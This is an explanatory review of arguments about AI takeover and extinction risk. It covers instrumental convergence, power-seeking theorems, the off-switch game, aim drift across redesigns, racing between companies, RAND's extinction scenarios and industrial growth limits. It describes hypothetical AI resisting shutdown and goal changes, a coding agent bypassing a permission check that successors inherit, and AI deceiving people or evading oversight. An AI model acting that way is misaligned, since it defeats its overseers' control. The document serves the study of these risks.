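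Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned the idea into a general thesis. He first argued that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so people cannot count on a very intelligent machine to be wise or kind. Instrumental convergence is the further claim that very different final goals make the same intermediate goals useful. Bostrom listed five:

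- Self-preservation, because an agent that still exists later can go on working towards its goal.
- Keeping its final goals unchanged, because an agent with different goals will stop working for the present ones.
- Better reasoning and more knowledge, because they lead to better decisions.
- Better technology, because it gets more out of the same inputs.
- More resources, because matter, energy and computing power serve almost any purpose.

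An agent that wanted only to calculate digits of pi could use every computer on Earth. It could also have reason to harm people, because they might switch it off and their bodies contain matter it could use. It might cooperate for years, then turn on humanity once it expected that doing so would produce more digits. A modest goal may not prevent this. An agent told to make 32 paperclips could use extra resources to check that there really were 32, then keep checking as long as it had no better use for those resources.

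Bostrom attached several qualifications. An agent might change its own goals to win a partner's trust, or because it has a goal about what its goals should be. Gathering resources may not be worth the effort for an agent that lacks advanced technology or has strong rivals. Self-improvement has very high value mainly when an agent's goals are open-ended and it could become the first superintelligence. He also noted that software can copy itself, so the survival of any one copy may matter little to it. A program could accept replacement by a successor that shared its goals, but it would have reason to resist a change to those goals.

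### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to replace these informal arguments with proofs. They used Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy yields the most reward over time.

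Suppose, for example, that an agent can settle permanently in one of four states. One is "switched off", and the agent can reach the other three only by staying on. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these states. The off state gets the highest reward in six of them, and in the other 18 the optimal policy is to stay on. Staying on is usually optimal because it gives access to three of the four states, even though the model includes no fear of death.

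The general theorem applies when the futures available after one action include a relabelled copy of those available after another. In that case, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the first action as favour the second. A sequel by Turner and Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), raises the guaranteed share from a half to three-quarters in a toy example much like the one above. It also suggests that in Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make dying immediately optimal.

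Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

Here *V*\* is the most reward an agent can collect starting from state *s* if its reward function is *R*. The formula averages this over many reward functions. The number *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The formula subtracts the reward for the present state because the agent can no longer affect it. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can choose which of two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

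These theorems cover only optimal policies in finite environments whose state the agent can fully observe. Trained systems are rarely optimal and rarely observe the full state of their environment. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to hold beyond these conditions but have not proved it. They also conjecture that keeping options open leads to gathering resources at other agents' expense, which is the step that matters most for loss of control. They write that they do not yet formally understand when, or whether, power-seeking in their sense takes power from other agents.

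### LeCun, Thorstad and Gallow

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate. They said that evolution gave this urge to humans and other social animals, but that AI systems have no such history. The theorems answer this argument, because the tendency they describe comes from the layout of the environment and needs no instincts. In an online debate the same year, LeCun also argued that people clever enough to build such a machine would hardly be foolish enough to give it a crude objective with no safeguards. The theorems do little to rebut this argument, because they count all possible reward functions, while designers choose theirs deliberately.

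The philosopher David Thorstad concludes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that counting the ways an agent's values could be rearranged is a poor guide to how any actual agent will behave. His example is a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. There are many more ways to harm her than to help her, so most rearrangements of decent people's values favour some crime. That doesn't make their decency a matter of luck, because upbringing shaped their values. Training also shapes an AI system's values, though imperfectly.

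He also uses the theorem itself to challenge the argument about shutdown. He replaces the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in. Either adding Dreamland is an easy fix for the danger, or a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same. In the second case, the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent would do, so the argument about shutdown loses its support too.

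Thorstad's more basic objection is that the case for catastrophe needs a much stronger claim than Bostrom's definition supplies. An agent won't necessarily pursue power just because power would help it, and it could pursue some power without disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The case for catastrophe has to show that AI systems will lack such competing concerns, or hold them too weakly for those concerns to restrain them.

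Proponents usually cite training failures. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to collect keys instead of using them to open chests, and another that put a bucket over its head so that it saw no unwatered tomatoes. He replies that these were very simple systems and that language models understand instructions far better. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model understands what people want, but weaker evidence about what an agent would do over a long task. The original argument was that a superintelligence might understand what its makers want and still not be motivated to do it.

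Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, accepts more of Bostrom's argument but still finds little danger. He imagines a superintelligence, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices those desires would make rational. For any two acts in a one-off decision, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. Gallow finds three general biases in Sia's choices, but none towards survival, technology or resources.

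Sia somewhat favours acts that leave less to chance. The expected value of an act with many possible outcomes averages the desirable and the undesirable, so it tends to be middling. An act with one sure result is more often the best option (and more often the worst). Since the effects of an upgrade are hard to foresee, this bias counts somewhat against self-improvement.

Sia also favours options that leave it more choices later. Suppose there are ten prizes, one a day, and each day Sia can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. On the first day it is much more likely to wait, because the best of the other nine prizes is probably better than the first. Gallow describes a game of Russian roulette in which survivors get to choose again. Sia often prefers playing it to a safe option that leaves it no further choices, so this is not a bias towards staying alive.

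The remaining bias is towards Sia keeping its desires, as Bostrom predicted. In Gallow's simplest case, Sia can keep its desires and then choose between two outcomes, or change them and end up with a third. Keeping them is better if Sia values either of the first two outcomes more than the third. If the three values are independent draws from the same distribution, that happens two times in three.

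Two-thirds is well short of certainty, and Gallow stresses that one outcome can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. For example, a person asked for a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to say either. He calls the thesis "mostly false" and thinks the true parts do not make catastrophe the default outcome.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that an agent that drops a goal makes no mistake in its choice of means, because it no longer has that goal to pursue. They accept that keeping a goal normally helps to achieve it. Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that the instrumental convergence thesis needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and that the existing accounts don't support the dangerous version of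 the thesis.

The remaining claim is conditional. A system has a reason to resist shutdown or retraining if it plans over long periods, if that would defeat one of its aims, and if none of its other aims weighs against resisting. This does not require assuming random desires. It shows how premise 3 could come true, but not how likely it is. Whether the conditions hold for a particular system depends on its training, and people have to find out by experiment.

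### A machine with a reason to accept the off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, describes a robot that does not meet these conditions. The robot is considering an action but doesn't know whether its human wants it done. It can act, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off. Because the robot's only aim is to benefit the human, it treats the human's decision as information about whether the action is wanted.

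Let *U* be the value of the action to the human, with zero for doing nothing. If the human always decides correctly, waiting beats the robot's best choice on its own by

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0),$$

which is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the action is worth +1 if the human wants it and −1 otherwise, and the robot thinks it 60% likely that the human does. Going ahead is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. Waiting is worth 0.6, because the human allows the action only if they want it. At 99% confidence, going ahead is worth 0.98 and waiting 0.99. At 100%, both are worth 1, so waiting has no advantage.

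The result changes if the human can make mistakes. Let *p* (at least one half) be the robot's confidence that it is right, and let *e* be the probability that the human decides wrongly. Waiting is then worth *p* − *e* and going ahead is worth 2*p* − 1, so waiting is better only if *e* < 1 − *p*. The robot therefore has reason to defer only as long as the human is less likely than the robot to be wrong. If the human errs 5% of the time, the robot has no reason to defer once it is more than 95% sure.

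Later work supports this pattern. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot facing a fully rational human never disables the switch. With a less rational human, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants, and even that may not be enough. But according to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot that is very uncertain asks so often that it is of little use.

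The game suggests that machines should be designed to stay uncertain about what people want, but it also shows how this principle could fail. A robot that is sure enough of what people want will stop deferring to them, even if it is wrong. Ever more capable successors, each with more data about people, would tend to become surer, and might have good grounds to think their judgement better than their operators'. The result also assumes that the robot's aim is to serve the human. A robot with some other aim would learn nothing relevant to that aim from the human's decision.

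### Whether aims survive redesign

Suppose developers do get the first system right. Its aims still have to come through the training of every successor. If each redesign keeps the intended aims with probability 0.99, and the redesigns are independent of one another, then 100 of them keep the aims with probability

$$0.99^{100}\approx 0.37.$$

If each redesign independently has a 1% chance of changing the system's aims, the chance that its original aims survive falls below 50% by the 69th redesign. For a 90% chance of keeping them through 100 redesigns, the failure rate would have to be about 0.1% per redesign.

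Error correction makes a system's aims much more likely to survive repeated redesign. If a test catches nine failures in ten and the developers repair them before the next round, the chance of losing the aims in each redesign drops from 1% to 0.1%, and the aims survive 100 redesigns with probability 0.90. Later repair also helps. If developers have a one-in-ten chance per round of restoring lost aims, the probability that the aims are intact settles at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01), or about 0.91, instead of falling toward zero as it would without repair.

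These figures rest on the assumption that the tests work equally well whether a system has the right or the wrong aims. Instrumental convergence casts doubt on that assumption, because a system with altered aims may have reason to protect them.

The assumption that rounds are independent is just as questionable, and without it the estimated risk could be higher or lower. If the 1% is the chance that the method was flawed from the start, the chance of keeping the aims is still 0.99 after 100 rounds. Aims may also shift a little each round rather than being either kept or lost entirely. A hundred shifts of equal size typically add up to about ten times one shift if their directions are random, and to 100 times if they all go the same way.

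*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) explains how self-improving AI might escape human direction through variation, selection and inheritance. In its example, a coding agent finishes a task by getting around a permission check. If nothing records the trick, the harm ends there. If the agent stores it as a reusable skill, gets a high score for it and later produces work on which developers train a new model, that model may inherit the trick. An evaluator that rewards finished tasks and overlooks broken permissions will favour such changes in every round. If the system also revises the evaluator, using outputs the evaluator has already approved, the evaluator can come to overlook more violations.

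Gong and colleagues call a gradual shift of an agent's priorities away from its intended goals *intent drift*. Existing studies show, for instance, that narrow training can alter a model's wider behaviour, but Gong and colleagues say these studies do not establish drift across successive updates. They recommend that developers check permissions when selecting an update, have someone independent verify each update, and record the source of every change so that they can undo it. Removing the original fault may not be enough, because later systems may already carry its effects.

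Peter Salib, a law professor, has argued that an AI may not want to improve itself, for much the same reason that people worry about building it. If nobody knows how to make a more capable system keep its maker's aims, the AI doesn't know either, and its successor would threaten the AI's own goals. Gallow's finding about unpredictable upgrades also weighs against Omohundro's view that self-improvement is almost unstoppable.

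How much protection this gives depends on how much an upgrade improves the AI and how likely it is to preserve the AI's aims. Suppose an upgrade makes the AI *k* times as effective and preserves its aims with probability *q*, and a successor with other aims is worth nothing to it. An AI that maximises its average result will upgrade if *qk* is more than one. At *q* = 0.99, a gain of just over 1% is enough. At *q* = 0.5, the upgrade has to more than double its effectiveness. The gain would have to be larger still if a successor with other aims would be hostile. Salib's argument is therefore strongest where preserving aims is very hard, and it weakens if the AI learns to preserve its own aims, which may not be the ones people intended.

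At present the developer decides whether to train a successor, so an AI system that declined to help would be disobeying an instruction. Its refusal might be fortunate, but people could not count on it, and the developer could give the work to a different system with fewer scruples or less foresight.

### Response time and the length of a cycle

A correction has to arrive before the system it was meant for is replaced. Suppose people need 90 days to notice a problem, decide what to do and act. If a new generation appears every 180 days, only half a generation passes, and the correction reaches the intended system. If a new generation appears every 30 days, that system is three versions out of date by the time people act, and it has already helped to build its replacement.

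Better monitoring shortens only the time it takes to notice a problem. If noticing, deciding and acting take 30 days each, instant detection still leaves a delay of 60 days, or two generations at the faster pace. Deciding may be the hardest part to speed up, since it can involve a board, a regulator or a rival company.

People can keep up if they hold back each successor until they have finished checking its predecessor. But if the check takes the full 90 days, it lengthens a 180-day cycle by half, to 270 days, and quadruples a 30-day cycle to 120 days. The faster AI systems can improve, the more progress a company gives up by waiting, so the temptation to skip the check is greatest when missing a fault would do the most damage.

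The time each redesign takes also limits the drift calculation. A hundred redesigns would take about 49 years at 180 days each, or a little over eight years at 30 days each.

### Approval without understanding

Human approval is a useful safeguard only if the people giving it understand what they are approving. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist and game theorist Conitzer (2026) considers a process in which AI does all the work and humans only approve the steps. At some point they may stop understanding the steps and let the process continue because the AI argues that it is safe. Conitzer compares them to a judge who must decide on bail and sees only that an opaque program has labelled the defendant high-risk. Experienced judges already tend to defer to such programs, even though the programs are simple and the judges know the setting well. People would find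 it even harder to overrule a superhuman system's opinion of its more capable successor.

Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) write in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* that as models near human ability in a field, human feedback may no longer contain enough information to improve them further. They take this as a reason to automate evaluation. But it is also a problem for human control, because people who can no longer tell a good answer from a better one will also have trouble spotting a subtly bad one.

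A popular proposal is to have AI systems do the research on keeping AI aligned. Conitzer welcomes the help but doubts that the work can be fully automated. Building the system that takes over the research would be the last alignment work people did, and they would have to get it right without a clear idea of what might go wrong.

He reached that view partly through experience. In October 2026 he took part in a working group, at an event of the nonprofit FAR.AI, that tried to list the conditions under which starting recursive self-improvement would make sense. The suggestions ran from fixing software vulnerabilities to making sure that the resulting AI didn't take over most of the universe. Conitzer thinks they varied so much because the participants had different outcomes in mind, and he sorts these into three levels:

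1. AI much like today's but far stronger, which breaks into computers and proves theorems with ease and reaches the physical world only through existing connections.
2. AI that acts in the physical world on its own, running and perhaps building factories of robots, while still reasoning in terms people can understand.
3. AI whose way of seeing the world is beyond people altogether. Asking them for guidance would be like asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or to Turkey.

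Better computer security is a sensible preparation for level 1. At level 3, meaningful human control would be impossible even if the AI wanted it, because people could not understand the questions. Conitzer says the process might fizzle out, and he doesn't claim that level 3 will happen, but he says he doesn't know how anyone would argue that it won't.

### Whether to start when a rival may

If the danger is unclear, a company could choose not to start a self-improvement process. The usual answer is that someone else will start one. People often call this a Prisoner's Dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither did. Conitzer checks whether the label fits, using a two-player game. Starting gives a player a benefit of 1 and causes expected damage of *r*, which falls on both players equally. In the first version,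 the damage doubles if both players start. In the second, it is the same whether one or both start, as it would be if such a process either always ended humanity or never did.

| Damage *r* | Do two starts double it? | Both start | Only you start | Only your rival starts | Neither starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Yes | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| 3/4 | Yes | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | 0 |
| 3/2 | Yes | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |
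| 3/2 | No | −1/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |

The numbers are each player's own payoffs. With doubled damage, both players start and benefit when *r* is 1/4. When *r* is 3/4, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gains by starting whatever the other does, but both end up at −1/2 when they could have had 0. When *r* is 3/2, starting hurts the player who does it, so neither should start, whatever the other does. The formulas behind the table show that the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when *r* is between 1/2 and 1.

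If a second start adds no damage, there is no Prisoner's Dilemma at any value of *r*. When *r* is below 1, starting is good for both sides. When it is above 1, there are two stable outcomes, in which either both hold back or both start. Each side does better to hold back if its rival does, but if the rival starts, the harm will happen anyway and the other side gains by starting too. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. Each might light candles because the other does, although neither would if they lived there alone. He thinks it would be crazy to end up there, and suspects that people would do so only by habit, after lighting smaller candles safely for years.

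The two versions call for different policies. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a promise to hold back needs enforcement, because each side gains by breaking it. In the flammable house, each side wants to hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same, so reassurance and inspection could be enough. Conitzer thinks the real situation is somewhere between the two.

His model assumes that the players agree about *r*, but real companies don't. Suppose one company puts it at 1/4 and the other at 3/2. If a second company starting would add to the damage, the worried company stays out. If it wouldn't, the worried company starts too, because it expects −1/2 from starting and −3/2 from staying out. One optimist is then enough to make every company start. Even if the machine never resisted its makers, people could each have a defensible reason to set off a process they expected to lose control of.

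### The "normal technology" objection

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think these arguments put too much weight on intelligence. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes intelligence from power, the ability to change one's environment. They argue that people today are far more powerful than people of the distant past, with much the same brains, because they have better tools, knowledge and institutions. An AI system likewise gets power largely through the organisations that adopt it. Organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes have serious consequences, and they usually want to see a system succeed at small jobs before they trust it with large ones. A machine that took orders absurdly literally would fail at the small jobs and so would not be given the large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor expect ordinary safeguards, such as narrow permissions,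 audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs, to do much to keep AI under control.

Even Anthropic's essay on self-improvement concedes part of this. Conitzer quotes its remark that more intelligence "can't hold elections sooner than a constitution dictates" or learn what a drug does over decades of use. He says this doesn't sound like his third level, and perhaps not even his second. The essay still encourages work on ways to slow or pause the technology.

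The objection is strong against the idea that a clever enough program could take over the world within hours, but weaker against other routes to a takeover. The company that trains a new AI system faces the fewest obstacles to adopting it, and can use it to help build the next one the same day, without waiting for hospitals or regulators. A record of success at small jobs is good evidence that a system is competent, but poor evidence of how it will act unobserved if it behaves well because people are watching. (Narayanan and Kapoor regard that as an engineering problem, and they may be right.) AI systems can also gain some power without anyone's permission, for example by hacking. Conitzer considers the risk that AI poses to computer security undeniable after the hacking incidents so far.

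Narayanan and Kapoor expect much of human work to become specifying and supervising what AI systems do. This is partly a forecast and partly a recommendation, and it holds only if organisations keep paying for supervision when their competitors stop. If institutions are the source of power, as their objection assumes, those institutions can also gradually hand it over. Their point about power still applies to a sudden escape, because a system that controlled every computer in its developer's building would need people, or machines that people had already built, to do anything outside the building.

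## Physical estimates of the danger to humanity and the biosphere

An AI system that had escaped human control would still have to do something physical before anyone died. It might try to kill people, perhaps because they could switch it off. This may not take much industry, but the system would have to overcome people who hide and fight back. It might instead take the land, energy and materials that living things need and use them for something else, killing people as a side effect. That would require no plan against anyone, but it would take far more industry than exists today.

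### Whether an AI could kill everyone on purpose

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published by the RAND Corporation in May 2025, is one of the few detailed studies of deliberate killing by AI. Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they counted only the death of every person as extinction, and asked whether an AI could cause it, leaving aside whether it would try. They examined how far an AI could worsen each of three dangers that people often call existential (nuclear war, disease and climate change).

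Nine countries together hold more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. Vermeer writes that even if an AI launched them all, the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors. There are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland, and the fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's conclusion that there was "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction".

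Disease came closer to threatening extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer thinks the species could recover from a few thousand. To leave fewer than 4,000 survivors out of 8.2 billion, a disease would have to kill about 99.99995% of people, including those it had trouble reaching. The team judged that engineered diseases could probably kill nearly everyone they infected. The bigger obstacle is that communities would isolate themselves once they saw what was happening, so the AI would have to find and kill them afterwards. The researchers could not determine whether this scenario is a likely extinction risk, but they did not rule it out.

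Ordinary global warming, even if an AI sped it up, would leave some places habitable, if only near the poles. But some industrial gases warm the planet far more per tonne than carbon dioxide does and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Releasing a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's yearly output of plastic, would leave nowhere habitable. The team accepted this as a true extinction threat and a potential refutation of their hypothesis, but they were unsure what AI would add to it. Someone would have to manufacture the gases on that scale without international monitors noticing.

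In all three scenarios, the researchers concluded, an AI would need four things:

- the aim of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems involved, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and to stay hidden for long enough;
- the ability to keep running without the people who maintain it.

An attempt lacking any one of these four requirements would fail, and none of the scenarios could happen by accident. Vermeer calls each of them immensely challenging, but thinks someone could plausibly build an AI that meets all four requirements, perhaps without meaning to. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged the systems of the time incapable of causing a loss of control. They would first have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, reaching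 real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Progress in these areas would bring an AI closer to meeting RAND's second and third requirements, but would do little for the fourth, which depends on robots and factories.

The RAND team distrusted the usual forecasts, which often put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 between 0 and 10%, and Vermeer gives no probability of his own. Failing to rule out a scenario is weak evidence that it would work. However, the team mostly examined each danger separately, and they acknowledge that a capable adversary might combine several, so that no single one would have to kill everyone. Vermeer opposes halting AI development as a precaution. He would rather reduce the number of nuclear weapons, restrict the most potent greenhouse gases and improve pandemic surveillance, all of which would also help against human attackers.

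The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, criticized the study's scope in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It saw no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods that people already know about, or why it would need robots when it could hire or deceive people. Its main objection was that RAND's threshold was too high, because conquerors seldom kill everyone to take control. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the population. An AI that took control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any means and at any speed. One reader replied that this objection changes the question, since RAND had deliberately studied only extinction.

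The Observatory is right that taking control is easier than killing everyone, and that lower threshold is the relevant one for permanent disempowerment. The Dutch example is weaker evidence about extinction. A German army was already in the country, and after the surrender it had soldiers and officials to govern with. An AI would need machines or human collaborators to do that work. If it wanted extinction, the collaborators would be helping to arrange their own deaths. It could lie to them, but it would have to keep up the lie for as long as it needed them.

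### Why a catastrophe is not yet extinction

RAND's pandemic scenario gets most of the way to extinction and then stalls on the last few communities. Sienicki and Sienicki treat this kind of gap as the central problem for any extinction argument. Their pathway-and-barrier approach breaks a scenario into steps and asks, for each one, what would carry it forward and what might stop it:

$$
\begin{aligned}
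\text{hazard} &\to \text{real-world effects} \to \text{large-scale spread} \to \text{failed intervention}\\
&\to \text{catastrophe} \to \text{failed preservation or recovery} \to \text{permanent outcome}
\end{aligned}
$$

Each step needs its own evidence, as does each premise of the whole argument. For example, the speed of air travel is a good reason to expect a pandemic to spread widely, but it is not evidence about whether the staff of an Antarctic station would survive until the pandemic ended.

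The chance that all these barriers fail depends on whether their failures are related. Suppose four barriers stand between an outbreak and extinction, and each has a one in ten chance of failing. If the failures are unrelated, the chance that all four fail is one in 10,000. But if whatever broke the first barrier gives each of the others an even chance of failing, the chance is 0.1 × 0.5³, or one in 80. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against assuming independence, because the same institutions and infrastructure often serve both to prevent a disaster and to recover from it, so that the collapse of a hospital system, for example, removes both protections.

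An intelligent adversary would make the failures even more closely related. A natural plague stops when it runs out of people to infect, but an AI trying to cause extinction could look for the survivors and try other methods, which is why RAND's researchers stress follow-up actions. The AI would have to take those actions after power stations and repair crews had begun to disappear. Whether a catastrophe could turn into extinction therefore depends heavily on whether machines could by then build and maintain other machines.

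### Grey goo and its limits

Self-replicating machinery is physical equipment, from molecular devices to automated factories, that can build more of itself. Each copy requires ore, energy and parts, so its replication is limited in ways that don't apply to software, which needs only another computer.

Drexler imagined the smallest-scale version of this danger in *Engines of Creation*. Artificial plants with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the 1980s could crowd out real plants and fill the world with inedible foliage. Artificial bacteria could spread on the wind and turn the biosphere to dust within days. People came to call this "grey goo". The prospect alarmed Joy enough that he argued in his 2000 essay for giving up some lines of research.

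The same year, nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas worked out some of the physics of "ecophagy", the eating of the environment, in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators*. Taking living matter apart and rebuilding it as machines uses about 100 megajoules per kilogram on his assumptions, and that energy ends up as heat. Replicators that worked slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere. Faster replicators would run hotter, and people would notice them sooner.

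A rough check gives similar numbers. Living things contain around 550 billion tonnes of carbon, or about 1.1 trillion tonnes of dry matter. Converting all of it would take 1.1 × 10²³ joules, at 100 megajoules per kilogram. Spread over 20 months, that is about 2,100 terawatts, which is a hundred times what humanity uses, or 4 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would trap about as much heat.

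Freitas concluded that vigilant people could detect every scenario he examined early enough to fight it. His limit on how fast and how secretly replicators could work helps only if someone can still respond. If an AI had already taken control, an attack that took 20 months could still succeed.

Drexler later played down the danger of an accident. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing does not need free-roaming replicators. It can use small factories that are fixed in place, run on specially prepared chemicals, and cannot mutate or live off natural resources. They thought someone could still build a dangerous replicator, but only with great difficulty and for little gain, and they recommended a ban. They worried more about new weapons. Their argument is a good answer to the fear that a manufacturer might release grey goo by mistake.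 It is less reassuring about a misaligned AI, because it relies partly on nobody having much reason to build a dangerous replicator. An AI seeking resources might have a reason to, though it would still find the replicator very difficult to build.

### Factories that build factories

More recent work deals with much larger machines that people already know how to make. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes three stages. First, AI systems direct human workers and raise physical output perhaps tenfold within a few years. Then robots replace the workers, and automated factories using present-day physical technology copy themselves about once a year. Eventually, nanotechnology might shorten the copying time to weeks or days.

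Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, derives the yearly figure from US government tables that record what each industry buys from every other industry and the buildings and equipment each one holds. He uses von Neumann's method for calculating the fastest rate at which such a system of industries can expand if it reinvests everything it makes. Binder applies this method to the 2017 tables, which cover 402 industries, and replaces human workers with robots and computer chips. In this calculation, output doubles roughly every year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction time.

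The present economy grows far more slowly because an extra factory is of little use without extra people to staff it. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most investment replaces worn-out equipment. If factories can make robot workers, that constraint disappears. The robots are a small part of the cost. In Binder's example, a $30,000 machine that works around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks. Even if robots and chips were ten times more expensive, the growth rate would hardly change. An economy that reinvested only half its output would still double every 20 months.

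Growth would start slowly, because few such robots exist and the machine tools for making them are scarce. In Binder's simulations, electricity generation doubles in about four years and doubles again in another two, while robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years.

Energy is the tightest constraint. An energy system cannot grow faster than it pays back the energy that went into building it, so with a payback time *T* the doubling time is at least

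$$T_{\text{double}} \ge T\ln 2 .$$

Binder's *The AI industrial explosion, part 4* estimates that present-day solar power, including all its suppliers, takes 1.6 years to generate the energy used to build it, so solar power alone could double about every 13 months at best. He then designs a faster system that uses thin plastic film lasting one year instead of glass panels lasting 25, because each generation of panels only has to last until the next is running. With batteries and 1,000 kilometres of transmission lines, this system would generate the energy used to build it in about ten days. After adding the factories and the delays between them, he estimates that its shortest possible doubling time is between ten days and a month.

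That limit is theoretical and applies to only one sector. The design needs solar-cell materials that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and Binder thinks robots and computer chips, which have long supply chains, may limit growth more than energy does. The yearly doubling is better supported because factories have run at those input levels, but it assumes AI that can do all the cognitive work people do and robots it can use for all the physical work. The person who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

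Binder answers some of the obvious objections. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short again. Slow adoption would delay the process but not stop it. Mining is only about 1% of output, so poorer ores would make little difference. Governments could forbid the robots, but every government would have to, and any country that allowed them would soon be much richer than its neighbours, so he expects at least one to allow them.

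### Thirteen doublings

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put this sort of growth at the centre of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). On the book's website, they write in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* that the AI will most likely consume the Earth for resources in pursuit of some other end. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if such systems use the world's resources for their own ends and don't care about people, "we tend to die as a side effect". The book tells the story of a fictional AI called Sable. According to *Book review*, on the blog I'd Rather Be Writing, the story ends with Sable's fusion plants multiplying until the Earth is too hot for people, though not for factories, and the oceans boil. In an interview quoted in Briefly's *Forget woke chatbots*, Yudkowsky said "the humans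 get cooked in a very literal sense".

The physics is simple enough to check. Almost all the energy that people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. If a machine economy burns fuel or runs reactors, it adds heat that was not there before, and the planet warms until it radiates the extra amount. Humanity now uses about 20 TW, and the Earth's surface measures 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres. After six doublings,

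$$20\ \text{TW}\times 2^{6}=1{,}280\ \text{TW},\qquad \frac{1.28\times10^{15}\ \text{W}}{5.1\times10^{14}\ \text{m}^2}\approx 2.5\ \text{W/m}^2 .$$

| Doublings | Energy use (TW) | Added heat (W/m²) | Years if use doubles yearly | Years at 2.3% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1,280 | 2.5 | 6 | 183 |
| 8 | 5,120 | 10 | 8 | 244 |
| 10 | 20,480 | 40 | 10 | 305 |
| 13 | 163,840 | 321 | 13 | 396 |

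The 2.5 watts per square metre at six doublings is close to the net warming effect of all human emissions so far. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, or about 122,000 TW in total, and the thirteenth doubling exceeds that.

The last column uses an old argument about economic growth. According to UC San Diego's *Outer limits diminishing resources*, the physicist Tom Murphy extrapolated past growth in energy use and found that the Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in a little over 400 years. He meant to show that such growth must end, not to predict the outcome. Economists commonly reply that productivity and substitution can loosen resource limits. Abbot and Malani's *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* combines simple economic and physical models to reconcile the two sides. With automated industry, Murphy's arithmetic would still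 apply, but people would have about a decade to react instead of four centuries.

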